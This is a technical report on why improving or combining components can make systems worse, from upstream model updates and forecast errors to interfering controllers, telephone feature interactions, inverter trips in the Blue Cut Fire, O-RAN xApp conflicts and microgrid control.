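In *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios*, Manoharan (2026) used European grid data to fit a standard statistical formula to how wind and solar forecast errors in different places tend to coincide, then used the formula to schedule generators in a simulation. With errors of realistic size, the formula worked about as well as the historical pattern itself. With errors eight times as large, it led to costs 0.90% higher than assuming that errors in different places were unrelated. This is probably because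 the formula leaves out the tendency of extreme shortfalls to happen together, though Manoharan did not verify this. Errors that large are far beyond anything in the historical record, so the result shows a risk of extrapolating with such formulas but doesn't suggest that they fail in ordinary use.

### How a better model can make a system worse

The flow-meter problem disappears once the company retrains its forecast. But Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found in *Fixes That Fail* that improving one model could harm a system even after engineers retrained everything that depended on it.

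Their definition of a self-defeating improvement starts with an upstream model, *v*, whose output feeds a downstream model, *w*. Engineers replace *v* with *v′*, which does at least as well on *v*'s own test. They then retrain *w* on the new output, which gives *w′*. If *w′* does worse than *w* on the downstream test, the change was self-defeating. The test data and scoring method stay the same throughout.

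To explain how this happens, Wu and colleagues divide the downstream error into three parts. We can write their equation with four error levels:

- *R*₀ is the lowest error anyone could achieve on the downstream task.
- *R*₁ is the lowest error possible for a downstream model that has to use *v*'s output.
- *R*₂ is the lowest error possible if that downstream model must also be of the type the engineers chose, such as a linear model.
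- *R*₃ is the error of the model the engineers actually trained.

The avoidable error is then

*R*₃ − *R*₀ = (*R*₁ − *R*₀) + (*R*₂ − *R*₁) + (*R*₃ − *R*₂).

The equation is true by definition, since the middle terms cancel. It is useful because each bracket has a different cause. Replacing *v* cannot change *R*₀, so if the replacement raises *R*₃, at least one bracket must have grown.

The first bracket, *R*₁ − *R*₀, is the upstream error. It grows when the new upstream model discards information that the downstream task needs. For example, a program that cleans up sensor readings might become more accurate on average by smoothing away brief vibrations. If those vibrations were the first sign of a worn bearing, a fault detector that uses the cleaned readings would get worse, and retraining it could not recover the lost signal.

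The approximation error, *R*₂ − *R*₁, grows when the downstream model is too simple to use the upstream model's improvement. In one of the paper's illustrations, the improved upstream model places points on a plane more accurately, but a straight line can no longer separate the two classes.

The estimation error, *R*₃ − *R*₂, grows when the downstream model is flexible enough to fit the new pattern but has too little data to learn it. The paper illustrates this with a curved boundary and six training examples.

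Updating one upstream model, *u*, can also make another, *v*, a worse match for it, even if *v* hasn't changed. Let *P* be the lowest downstream error possible if *u* had an ideal partner in place of *v*. The upstream error then splits in two: *R*₁ − *R*₀ = (*R*₁ − *P*) + (*P* − *R*₀). Wu and colleagues call *R*₁ − *P* the compatibility error. It can rise after an update if the old *u* and *v* made opposite errors that cancelled out. It can also rise if the new *u* makes the same predictions as *v*, because the downstream model then loses information that only the old *u* supplied.

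In a power grid, errors in separate forecasts can offset each other. The safe capacity of a power line depends on the weather, so a scheduling program may use forecasts of both line capacity and demand. *Probabilistic Dynamic Line Rating with Line Graph Convolutional LSTM* (2025) tested several capacity forecasts alongside a demand forecast from Texas that tended to be too high. With the most cautious capacity forecast, correcting the schedule in real time cost less than it did with perfect knowledge of line capacity, because the caution left a margin that absorbed errors in the demand forecast. The caution also made the original schedule more expensive, so a more accurate capacity forecast could still be worth having.

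### The car and pedestrian experiment

Wu and colleagues tested their idea on a vision system of the kind a self-driving car might use. Two cameras sit side by side, and a nearby object shifts more between their images than a distant one. The upstream model estimates this shift, called disparity, and a fixed formula divides a constant by the disparity to get depth. Separate models then use these depths to detect cars and pedestrians in three dimensions.

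The original upstream model was trained to minimise errors in depth, which made it more accurate for distant objects, where a small mistake in disparity becomes a large mistake in distance. The new version was trained to minimise errors in disparity. The upstream test also measured disparity, so the new version counted as an improvement, with an average error of 1.21 instead of 1.28.

They used KITTI, a collection of street scenes, and tried two detector designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet. The table gives average precision in three dimensions (higher is better). The last column shows the detectors' scores with the correct disparities.

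| Detector | Original upstream model | New upstream model | Correct disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Car detection became slightly worse with both designs. The researchers attribute this to upstream error, because most cars were far away and the new model was less accurate at a distance. For pedestrians, Point-RCNN's score fell by almost seven points. Frustum PointNet's score stayed level on this measure but fell from 50.49 to 48.29 when the researchers scored positions as seen from above.

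The pedestrian result is more surprising, because the test included only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new upstream model was better. But the detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier. Wu and colleagues suspected that this noise made it harder for the detectors to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they retrained the detectors on nearby pedestrians only, both scored higher with the new upstream model than with the original. Point-RCNN scored 34.20 with the new model and 30.53 with the original, and Frustum PointNet scored 46.14 and 44.10. The repair was not a clear gain for Point-RCNN, since it had scored about 34.20 before the upstream model or the training data changed.

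For the car result, it is fair to say that the new model was never really better and that the researchers scored it with the wrong measure. But upstream teams often have to choose a measure without knowing what every downstream user needs. The wrong measure is a weaker explanation for the pedestrian result, because the new model was better at the distances that counted. The last column also shows that correct disparities helped every detector a great deal. Wu and colleagues say that upstream improvements often help downstream models, and they claim only that engineers cannot count on this.

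Training all the models together would avoid some of these problems. But a grid operator that buys its weather forecasts usually cannot retrain the supplier's model, and a supplier with hundreds of customers could not suit them all.

### A worked example: a better forecast and more shortages

On a hypothetical small grid, a program schedules generators each hour to meet the forecast demand plus a margin of 50 MW. The operator replaces the forecast with one that has a lower average error. The figures in this example are invented and cover 1,000 hours, 100 of them at peak demand.

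| | Old forecast | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Error in each of the 900 ordinary hours | 40 MW | 20 MW |
| Peak hours with a forecast that is too low | 20, each by 60 MW | 60, each by 80 MW |
| Peak hours with a forecast that is too high | 80, each by 60 MW | 40, each by 30 MW |
| Average error | 42 MW | 24 MW |
| Hours of shortage | 20 | 60 |
| Energy not supplied | 200 MWh | 1,800 MWh |

The average error falls by more than 40%, because most hours are ordinary and the new forecast is twice as accurate in them. The 50 MW margin covers every error in those hours under either forecast. At peak demand, the old forecast sometimes leaves the grid 10 MW short. The new one leaves it 30 MW short and does so three times as often, so the unsupplied energy rises ninefold. The forecasting team has met its target, and the scheduling program works as before.

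The new forecast is still better than the old one if someone adjusts the margin. With a margin of 20 MW in ordinary hours and 80 MW at peak, the grid would have no shortages and hold only about half as much spare capacity as it does now. The new forecast is therefore not a self-defeating improvement as Wu and colleagues define it, because their definition requires harm even after the downstream part has adapted. But an operator may leave the margin unchanged because it is a fixed rule that has worked for years and nobody thinks of it as part of the forecast.

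Hong and Lee found a similar pattern in real forecasts of Californian demand. They retrained one of their models with a method meant to control both rare large errors and systematic bias. Its average error fell from 4.26% to 3.84%, but the share of hours in which it predicted too little demand rose from 44.9% to 64.3%, and the reserve needed to cover nearly all such errors rose from 14.86% to 17.45% of the forecast. They did not simulate a grid, so the experiment does not show that shortages would have followed. The same retraining improved all three figures for another of their models, so an operator who saw only the average error could not have known which outcome to expect.

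Even without a shortage, a more accurate forecast is not always more useful. In Manoharan's simulation of the German grid, a forecast that scored 12% better on accuracy changed the average cost by less than 0.1%. A forecast trained directly to reduce cost scored 18.5% worse on accuracy than one trained for accuracy, but cost 2.82% less to use. The simulation scheduled each hour separately and left out many features of a real grid, such as limits on how fast generators can change their output.

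Better forecasts can still be very valuable. In *Environment-Dependent Components Identification of Behind-the-Meter Resources via Inverse Optimization* (2025), a more accurate load forecast cut the cost of real-time adjustments by 58.4% and the simulated system's total operating cost by 17.6%. The direction of a forecast's errors can matter even more. *How optimistic inflow forecasts distort dispatch, prices, and contracts* (2026) simulated Brazil's grid, which depends on hydroelectric dams. Relying on optimistic forecasts of river flow delayed the use of other power plants until reservoirs ran low, and average operating costs over five years were about seven times as high.

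### Do these effects persist in newer systems?

Recent studies have mostly examined systems that combine several language models or AI agents. They show whether more capable models eliminate the problem, but not how often it would occur in a waterworks.

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) took language models that judged how relevant documents were to a search and replaced them with newer versions, keeping the instructions the same. The newer versions were not consistently better. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, exact agreement with human judges on one set of searches fell from 55.80% to 35.63% under one set of instructions, but rose from 38.95% to 45.06% under another. The effect of the upgrade therefore depended on the instructions the model was given.

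Even where the overall score improved, the new model got some judgements wrong that the old one had got right. Under the simpler instructions, the rate of these new errors was 28.0% for the GPT upgrade and 2.3% for a minor update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. Small updates may be safer than large ones, but operators would still have to test them to know.

In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) traced failures to what one stage passed to the next. They split mathematics problems into stages, each handled by a separate call to the same model. One model solved 15.0% of the problems when each stage could see only the previous stage's output, and 55.5% when every stage could also see the original problem. In a similar three-stage system, rewording one stage's instructions changed the loss in accuracy from 4.5 to 36.5 percentage points.

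Three of the newest models tested lost 23 points on average, compared with 34 for three older ones, so the loss was smaller but still present. The models were fairly small. Designers can also avoid much of the loss by giving every stage access to the original problem.

Adding more agents has mixed results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 arrangements of agents and found that performance ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis to 70.0% worse on a planning task. Agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a central coordinator checked their work. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) found that better organisation helps when a group handles information badly, but loses its advantage when a stronger model can do the same job directly.

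Researchers have built opposing assumptions into their methods. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) assumes, for the sake of analysis, that improving one module can only improve the others. *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* (2025) considers tuning each component separately inadequate, because people's preferences for the whole system do not divide neatly into preferences for each part. Evidence from Wu, Yu and their colleagues shows that the first assumption is unsafe as a general rule, though it may hold for a particular system.

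In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) analysed 150 incidents in systems with at least two interacting AI components. In one, a routine job switched the model that a search system used to index documents, but not the matching model that encoded users' questions. The system kept returning documents, but most were irrelevant, and a language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days before a user complained. Of the 150 incidents, 51% were silent in this way. These took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. Because the sample excludes other kinds of system, it does not show how common such failures are overall.

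*Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026) draws on twelve months of running compound AI systems for businesses. Monitoring each model separately missed problems in the whole chain. But engineers could replace one model at a time and measure the result, which shortened a typical round of improvement from two or three weeks to two or three days. Dividing a system into modules is still useful when engineers test the whole system after each replacement.

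### What ordinary software has in common

Many of these problems are older than machine learning. Software engineers already used the term visibility debt for programs that other people use without telling the owner. Sculley and colleagues also cite the trading company Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete code behaved unexpectedly. Several of Paul and Nandy's incidents were also ordinary programming faults. In one, a tiny rounding difference made a strict comparison fail, and the system silently dropped 23% of its results. Stricter rules about the format of data passed between components, which would work equally well without any AI, eliminated 92% of such integration failures in their test system.

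Hidden dependencies are harder to find when they run through data rather than code. Standard programming tools can list every piece of code that uses a given function, but Sculley and colleagues found that comparable tools for data were far less common. An operator could record who uses each forecast and require permission for new uses.

Distribution shift closely resembles the problem with Ariane 5's reuse of older software. The limit in that software was a definite number that an engineer could have compared with the planned trajectory. A learned component's limits aren't written in its code, so engineers have to estimate them by testing. Conventional software can also produce confident output from bad input, as MCAS did.

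Of the changes a learned component brings, feedback through training data has the weakest parallel in older systems. An ordinary program does not rewrite its own rules in response to the results of its earlier decisions, although adaptive controllers came close. An operator can prevent this feedback by freezing the model after training, but the frozen model will gradually become out of date as customers install solar panels or change how they use water.

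## How can controllers that each work make a system unstable together?

Controllers can interfere with each other more directly than forecasts do. When several controllers act on the same equipment, each responds to what the others have just done, and together they can enlarge a disturbance that any one of them alone would have removed. This can happen with or without machine learning.

### Two controllers on one measurement

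Suppose the voltage at some point on a power line should stay at a set value, and *x* is its deviation from that value. At each step, a controller measures *x* and applies a correction of *kx* in the opposite direction. The number *k* is the controller's gain. The next deviation is

*x* − *kx* = (1 − *k*)*x*.

With a gain of 1.2, the factor 1 − *k* is −0.2. The controller overcorrects a little, so at every step the deviation changes sign and shrinks to a fifth of its size. An engineer who tested this controller would be satisfied with it.

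Now someone connects a second, identical controller to the same measurement. Neither adjusts for the other's correction, so each subtracts 1.2*x* and the factor becomes 1 − 2.4 = −1.4. The table shows how a deviation of 10 volts changes with one controller and with two.

| Step | Deviation with one controller (V) | Deviation with two controllers (V) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 | −14 |
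| 2 | 0.4 | 19.6 |
| 3 | −0.08 | −27.4 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 38.4 |
| 5 | −0.003 | −53.8 |

On a real line, the swings would stop growing once the controllers reached the limits of their output or protective equipment disconnected something.

The deviation shrinks only if the factor lies between −1 and 1, so the gains of all the controllers must add up to more than 0 and less than 2. Adding a second controller sometimes helps. If each has a gain of 0.5, one alone halves the deviation at every step, while the two together remove it in a single step. But the limit applies to the total gain, which a test of one controller does not measure. This is also true if one controller is learned and the other conventional.

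*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes a general version called accidental steering. Several agents each shift some quantity by too little to cross a threshold, but their combined shift crosses it, and the actions that used to help then do harm. No agent can see the others' contributions, so none has the information to determine when to stop. The paper contains no experiments, but it cites a real case in which two simple pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. This can happen if each program sets its price at a fixed multiple of the other's and the product of the two multiples is greater than 1, which makes both prices keep rising.

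### Delay and varying gain

Delay lowers the limit on total gain. If the controllers act on a measurement that is one step old, they keep correcting for a step after the deviation has disappeared, which pushes the voltage too far the other way. If *K* is the total gain, the next deviation equals the present one minus *K* times the previous one. The deviation then dies out only if *K* is between 0 and 1, which is half the range allowed without the delay.

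Two controllers with gains of 0.6 have a total gain of 1.2. Without delay, they behave like the single controller in the table. With one step of delay, a deviation of 10 volts becomes −14 volts at the third step, 19.1 at the sixth and −25.5 at the ninth. With the same delay, either controller alone would still bring the deviation to zero. An upgrade can therefore cause instability without changing any gain, if the new program takes longer to compute or the measurements take longer to arrive.

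Engineers can usually look up the gain of a conventional controller, but a learned controller's effective gain, the ratio of correction to deviation, may vary with the input. Imagine two copies of a controller that correct the same voltage at the same time, each with an effective gain of 0.8 for deviations of up to 5 volts and 1.2 for larger ones. A deviation of 4 volts goes to −2.4, then 1.4, and soon vanishes. A deviation of 6 volts goes to −8.4, then 11.8, and keeps growing. Engineers who tested the pair only with small disturbances would find nothing wrong. Conventional controllers can have curved responses too, but their designers chose the curve and know where it is steepest.

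### Neighbours on a real power line

Controllers on a power network usually measure voltage at different places, so they interfere with each other less than two controllers that share a measurement. Controllers that are close together, however, can interfere almost as much. Russell, Hamilton and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Voltage Regulation with Optimal Design of Decentralized Volt-VAr Control*, studied inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. Inverters can raise or lower the local voltage by supplying or absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering energy. The inverters in the study followed conventional rules, in which a fixed slope determines how strongly an inverter reacts to a voltage deviation.

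The paper lists how strongly two neighbouring points on a real network respond to each other's reactive power. From these figures we can calculate that a single inverter at either point has a slope limit slightly above 0.6, beyond which the voltage becomes unstable. If inverters at both points use the same slope, the limit drops to about 0.32. Two inverters with slopes of 0.5 would therefore each pass a test alone but make the voltage unstable when used together, much as in the worked example.

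Many designs avoid this by smoothing the inverter's output with a filter. Russell and colleagues left the filter out because the relevant standard does not strictly require one and they wanted to study the worst case. They also found a better remedy than weakening every inverter's response. They checked the stability of the whole network directly instead of using the simpler, more cautious limits from earlier work, which let them choose steeper slopes and regulate the voltage more effectively in simulation.

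### The feature interaction problem

Telephone engineers met a similar problem in software long before power grids used machine learning. Computer-controlled exchanges appeared in the 1960s and let telephone companies add optional features to the basic call. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, defines a feature interaction as a way in which features modify or influence another feature in determining how the whole system behaves.

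*Special issue on feature interaction in communications and software systems* (Turner and Magill, 2013) gives a classic example of two conflicting phone features. Call forwarding on busy sends a call to another number if the user is already on the phone. Call waiting lets the user accept the new call. Each feature works on its own, but if a user has both and a second call arrives, the software cannot carry out both instructions.

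Zave lists many less obvious cases. In one, call blocking stops an unwelcome caller from ringing the phone, but voice mail treats the call as unanswered and invites the caller to leave a message. Another case closely resembles that of the two controllers. Alice and Bob each use a feature that waits until both their phones are free and then connects them. When both phones become free, the two copies of the feature start calling at the same moment, find the lines busy and give up. Both try again after the same short wait and fail again, although the phones are free between attempts.

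Engineers cannot forbid all interactions, because some are useful. If a subscriber has two ways of handling a busy line, a rule that gives one priority is a deliberate interaction. Zave stresses that most research on the subject wrongly assumes that all interactions are bad. A tester therefore has to find the interactions and decide which ones people want.

Braithwaite and Atlee report in *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions* that companies had implemented thousands of telephone features, with too many possible combinations for people to compare. A system with 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. At one minute per test, without a break, testing every pair would take almost a year, and testing every triple would take more than 300 years.

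Braithwaite and Atlee proposed describing each feature in a precise table, so that a program could compare the tables and find certain kinds of conflict before anyone built the feature. This is sensible for rules that people have written down, but much harder to apply to a learned component, which has no complete specification to put in a table. Researchers have also been slow to establish which combinations of features matter. Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues wrote in *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild* (2013) that researchers still knew too little about the kinds of interaction that occur in real systems.

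### Driving features that override each other

Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues worked with the company IEE to look for the problem in a partial self-driving system, in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (2018). The system had four features: cruise control that kept a safe distance from the car ahead, one that obeyed traffic signs, one that braked for pedestrians, and one that braked for other obstacles. All four could command the brakes and the throttle, so another piece of software, the integration component, selected which command to carry out.

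Some conflicts were easy to foresee. If cruise control commands the car to accelerate while a pedestrian steps into the road, the braking command should take priority. In other conflicts, such as when a traffic light is about to turn red and the car ahead speeds up to get through, the right choice depends on whether the car can stop safely, and therefore on its speed, the weather and the distance to the car behind. IEE's engineers had written two alternative sets of priority rules to settle the conflicts they knew about, and the researchers tested both.

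The researchers ran the software in a simulator with one other car, a pedestrian, a traffic sign and fog. A search program varied the starting positions, speeds and fog to find situations in which the car broke a safety requirement, such as not hitting a pedestrian. They counted a result as an interaction failure only if the complete system broke the requirement but the feature responsible for it did not when run alone in the same situation. This is a stricter test than most accident reports allow, because it directly compares the complete system with the single feature.

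The search ran 20 times on each version of the system, for 12 hours each time. It found an average of 5.9 interaction failures in one version and 7.2 in the other. A search that aimed only to exercise every branch of the integration component's logic found an average of 0.4 and 1.8. Adding a search for broken safety requirements raised these averages to 2.1 and 2.8. All three searches exercised every branch, so engineers who took full branch coverage as proof of thorough testing would have missed most of the failures.

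The researchers showed four of the failures, chosen at random, to experts at IEE, who had not known about them. The experts agreed that interactions had caused all four and identified ways to prevent them by changing the integration component. The experiment found real design faults while they were still cheap to repair. It does not show how often such situations would arise on the road, because the program deliberately searched for bad cases. The faults were in the rules for combining features, so they are not evidence that learned components pose a special danger.

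More recent work covers cars that react to each other, not just features within one car. Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that common methods test a single autonomous vehicle in traffic the tester has set in advance. They developed a way to search for simple scenarios in which several autonomous vehicles interact, to reveal dangerous situations that the usual tests miss.

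Chu (2023), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, objects that priority rules settle a conflict by picking one winner and disabling the other features, even if those features also meet important requirements. The alternative is to relax the requirements of one or more features for a short time, so that all of them can keep working in part. This suits goals that a system can meet by degrees, such as keeping a certain distance, better than goals it either meets or fails.

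### The Blue Cut Fire

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut Fire reached an important group of power lines in southern California. By the end of the day it had caused 15 faults on high-voltage lines, and four of those faults led to a loss of solar power. NERC, which sets and enforces reliability standards for the North American grid, describes the event in its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017).

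The largest loss came at 11:45 a.m., when two conductors of a 500-kilovolt line short-circuited. Protective equipment cleared the fault normally in about 42 milliseconds. Inverters across a wide area stopped their output in response to the fault, and the grid lost 1,178 megawatts, even though the fault had not cut off any solar plant.

About 700 megawatts of this came from inverters that measured the grid's frequency incorrectly. The American grid runs at 60 hertz, and the inverters were set to disconnect within 10 milliseconds if the frequency fell to 57 hertz. They calculated frequency almost instantaneously from the shape of the voltage wave. The fault distorted the wave and shifted it suddenly, which produced a false reading below 57 hertz, although the true frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz. After disconnecting, the inverters could not return for about five minutes.

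About another 450 megawatts were lost when inverters paused because the voltage had dropped below 90% of normal. These inverters stayed connected and returned to their earlier output over about two minutes. Inverters supplying a further 100 megawatts disconnected because of excess current inside them, for reasons the manufacturers were still investigating.

The settings came from two standards. NERC's own standard listed "instantaneous trip" next to 57 hertz, and many manufacturers took this to mean that inverters had to disconnect at once. NERC's investigators recommended reviewing whether the standard should make clear that inverters may disconnect at that point but do not have to. Many manufacturers had also taken default settings from a standard for small generators on local networks, where a main concern was that a generator might keep powering a section cut off from the grid. Quick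 disconnection makes sense there, but it is a poor rule for large solar plants on the main grid, which needs their power most during a disturbance.

Machine learning played no part in this case. It shows that ordinary devices with fixed settings can turn a routine fault into a large loss of power if many of them respond in the same way at once. It was partly a component failure, since the frequency reading was wrong, and partly a common-cause failure, since so many inverters shared the same settings. The inverters that paused at low voltage did what their settings required. One inverter dropping out for five minutes does little harm, so testing a single unit would not have revealed how serious the combined effect could be.

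To fix the problem, the manufacturer whose inverters had misread the frequency agreed to make them wait five seconds before disconnecting for low frequency. Delay made the two controllers in the worked example less stable, but it helps here because the distortion ends long before the five seconds are up. Engineers therefore can't assume that either fast or slow responses are always safe.

After the disturbance, the grid operator and the local utility looked for similar losses and found a total of eleven by May 2017. NERC's simulations suggested that a single fault could expose about 7,200 megawatts of inverters to low voltage, and that the inverters would have to restore their output within five seconds to keep the grid well clear of automatic power cuts. The problem was also hard to eliminate. NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report* (2023) describes a widespread loss of solar power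 in Utah on 10 April 2023 and mentions numerous earlier events in which several plants dropped out during faults that had cleared normally.

### Learned voltage controllers

Most evidence that learned controllers interfere with each other comes from simulations. Evidence from live public networks is lacking, so the experiments show that interference is possible and that some remedies work, but not how common interference is.

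In *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, Cui, Li and Zhang (2021) used a neural network to control reactive power at each controlled point of a simulated 33-point distribution network. Each controller learned by reinforcement learning from the voltage at its own location, without communicating with the others. When there was no limit on how sharply the controllers could respond, the voltages oscillated very widely, even though training penalized large voltage deviations.

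They then proved that the voltages settle after a small disturbance if the slope of each controller's response stays above zero and below a certain limit. For a single controller, in suitable units, the limit is 2, as in the worked example. For a whole network, the limits depend on how strongly reactive power at each point affects the voltage everywhere else. The researchers built these constraints into the structure of the neural networks, so training could not produce a controller that violated the limits.

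The limited controllers were stable and also performed better than conventional ones. On a combined measure of voltage deviations and control effort, where lower is better, they averaged 0.36, compared with 0.44 for the best controllers with a constant gain. They settled on good responses even though they learned only from local data. The limits provided the coordination, because the researchers had calculated them from a model of the entire network. Rebuilding part of the network or adding controllers at new points would require calculating the limits again.

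The experiment does not fully show whether the instability came from interference between controllers or from bad individual controllers, because Cui and colleagues did not run each unlimited controller by itself. A controller with a steep enough response can be unstable alone. But the proof shows that a safe slope for one controller depends on the slopes of its neighbours.

*Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution* (Dong and Cui, 2026) describes controllers that adjust to each other without exchanging messages. Each controller keeps its gain fixed for a while, records the voltage deviations at its own location, and then changes the gain to reduce a cost function for the whole network. A controller cannot see what its actions do elsewhere, but in the paper's model its own measurements contain information about those effects because influence is symmetrical.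 Reactive power at point A affects the voltage at point B exactly as much as reactive power at B affects the voltage at A.

In a simplified version of the method, applied to the worked example, the cost is the square of the next deviation. Its rate of change with respect to either controller's gain is then −2 times the present deviation times the next one. A single controller measures a deviation of 10 volts followed by −2, which gives +40. A positive number means that a higher gain would raise the cost, so the controller should lower its gain. With two controllers, each measures 10 volts followed by −14, and this larger overshoot gives +280. Each should therefore lower its gain by much more, even though neither has any information about the other. The full method adds up similar products over a longer record and includes a penalty for high gains.

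In simulation, the method adapted the gains successfully as conditions changed. However, somebody still has to set bounds for each gain that leave a sufficient margin of stability. The exact result also assumes a simplified model of the network and no outside disturbance while a controller is recording. For example, a cloud passing over a solar farm during that time would change the voltage for reasons unrelated to the gains.

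Other researchers are less optimistic about purely local learning. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (2025) says a weakness of existing methods is that controllers trained only on local data, without information about neighbouring points, face significant uncertainty. It adds that controllers trained to regulate a single point have limited effect in practice, and it describes coordinating controllers without revealing customers' data as still an open problem.

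The two positions are compatible, since Cui and colleagues used knowledge of the whole network to set their limits. Communication may also matter less for safety than for performance. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) trained controllers for a simulated university microgrid (a small local power grid) and varied how much information they could exchange. The controllers learned to imitate a central optimiser that had information about the whole grid. On a day that was not in the training data, all of them did much better than no control.

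### Control programs in mobile networks

The feature interaction problem has returned to telephone networks in a new form. Open RAN is a design for mobile networks that lets operators install control programs from different suppliers. These programs, called xApps, adjust the radio equipment within a second or less, and many use machine learning. According to *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025), the specifications require developers to train and validate each model before release, but xApps that pass this stage can still conflict when they run together.

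Conflicts are easiest to find when two xApps set the same parameter. In an example from *Learning and Reconstructing Conflicts in O-RAN* (2024), one program adjusts the parameter to carry more data and another adjusts it to save energy. The network's software can detect such a conflict in advance because every xApp must declare which parameters it will control. These declarations are less helpful when xApps change different parameters with overlapping effects. *QACM* (2024) describes one xApp that changes how strongly phones favour a particular cell and another that tilts the antennas. Both changes can move the boundary at which phones switch between cells.

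In some conflicts, two programs make each other's results worse even though neither their settings nor their targets appear to overlap. *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (2025), which reports on a testbed deployment, describes these conflicts as the hardest to detect. Because nobody can list them in advance, operators have to watch for an unexplained drop in performance after installing a new xApp.

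Coordination helps here too. Adamczyk and Kliks (2023), in *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC*, simulated a network with a component that detects conflicting decisions and balances control between the xApps. With this component, the network performed significantly better but was slightly less reliable.

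## What changes when machine learning runs parts of a small power grid?

The learned controllers in the experiments above all regulate voltage. A grid also needs demand forecasts, fault protection, and a schedule for its generators and batteries, and an operator could give each of these jobs to a different learned component. Gazos and colleagues studied what might happen then in microgrids, small power grids that can separate from the main one. They chose microgrids partly because the quantities involved, such as weather and consumption, are fewer and better understood than those a self-driving car has to handle. If learned components cause trouble even in microgrids, they may well do so in other familiar systems.

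### How a microgrid works

A microgrid is a group of local generators, storage and loads (anything that consumes electricity) that the main grid's operators can treat as a single controllable unit. It might supply a hospital, a military base or a village. One connection joins it to the main grid. If the main grid fails, the microgrid can disconnect and keep supplying its own customers. Engineers call this island mode.

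Supply has to match demand at every moment. Too much power makes the grid's frequency rise, and too little makes it fall. Heavy spinning generators slow these changes because their rotors store energy, a property called inertia. Microgrids have little of it, because they are small and often rely on solar panels and batteries, which have no rotors. For small deviations, the frequency changes at a rate of

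*f*Δ*P* / (2*E*),

where *f* is the normal frequency, Δ*P* is the surplus power and *E* is the energy stored in the rotors. Suppose the rotors of a 50-hertz microgrid store 1,000 kilojoules and the surplus is 200 kilowatts. The frequency then rises by 50 × 200 / (2 × 1,000), or 5 hertz, per second. On a grid with a thousand times as much stored energy, the same surplus would raise it by only 0.005 hertz per second.

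Engineers therefore divide the control of a microgrid into levels according to how fast each has to act.

| Level | Time scale | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Less than a second | Local controllers steady the voltage and frequency, using only their own measurements |
| Secondary | Less than an hour | A central controller manages power, loads and storage across the microgrid |
| Tertiary | More than an hour | The main grid's management system fits the microgrid into the wider grid's needs |

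### Five descriptors

Gazos and colleagues, three sociologists and two computer scientists, combined normal accident theory, high reliability theory and STAMP into five descriptors of a system. The descriptors are meant to show designers where a machine learning component could introduce a weakness.

| Descriptor | Range | Example in a microgrid |
|---|---|---|
| System behaviour | Linear to complex | Several functions depend on the same forecast |
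| Mode of control | Tight to loose coupling | Low inertia leaves little time to respond |
| Points of control | Centralised to decentralised | One controller schedules everything, or each building schedules its own equipment |
| System dynamics | Low to high | Clouds change the solar output within minutes, and new equipment changes the grid itself |
| Adaptive capacity | Low to high | Controllers have trained on rare events and have an up-to-date picture of the grid |

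The descriptors affect one another, so a change that improves one may worsen another. The study shows this for three essential microgrid functions.

**Forecasting** predicts how much power customers will use over the coming hours or days. With warning of a jump in demand, a controller can charge a battery or start a generator beforehand, and choose which to do first. This loosens the coupling. But other functions rely on the same forecast, so a single error can affect all of them. The operator also loses the time gained if they respond to a better forecast by holding less power in reserve.

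**Fault detection** involves noticing a fault, identifying its type and location, and isolating it. This is harder in a microgrid than in a conventional grid because current can flow in either direction, and a fault outside the microgrid may require switching to island mode while a fault inside it does not. A learned detector can distinguish more kinds of fault and catch anomalies that fixed limits miss. However, Gazos and colleagues warn that complex models take longer to run, and a microgrid's low inertia leaves little time to respond. Adding or removing a generator also changes the pattern of currents, so the detector needs retraining. Each retraining can introduce mistakes, and it can erase what the model had learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

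Jhala, Arnold and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about speed. In *Microgrids R&D Strategic Plan*, a draft for the US Department of Energy, they expect AI to make fault detection faster as well as more accurate. The two views may both be right, depending on when the model runs. In one design in the plan, AI chooses the settings of conventional relays, the devices that trigger circuit breakers. It can do the slow calculation before any fault occurs, so the relay acts as fast as it did before. A model that has to analyse the fault before the breaker opens adds its own running time. Neither document reports measurements that would show how much this delay matters.

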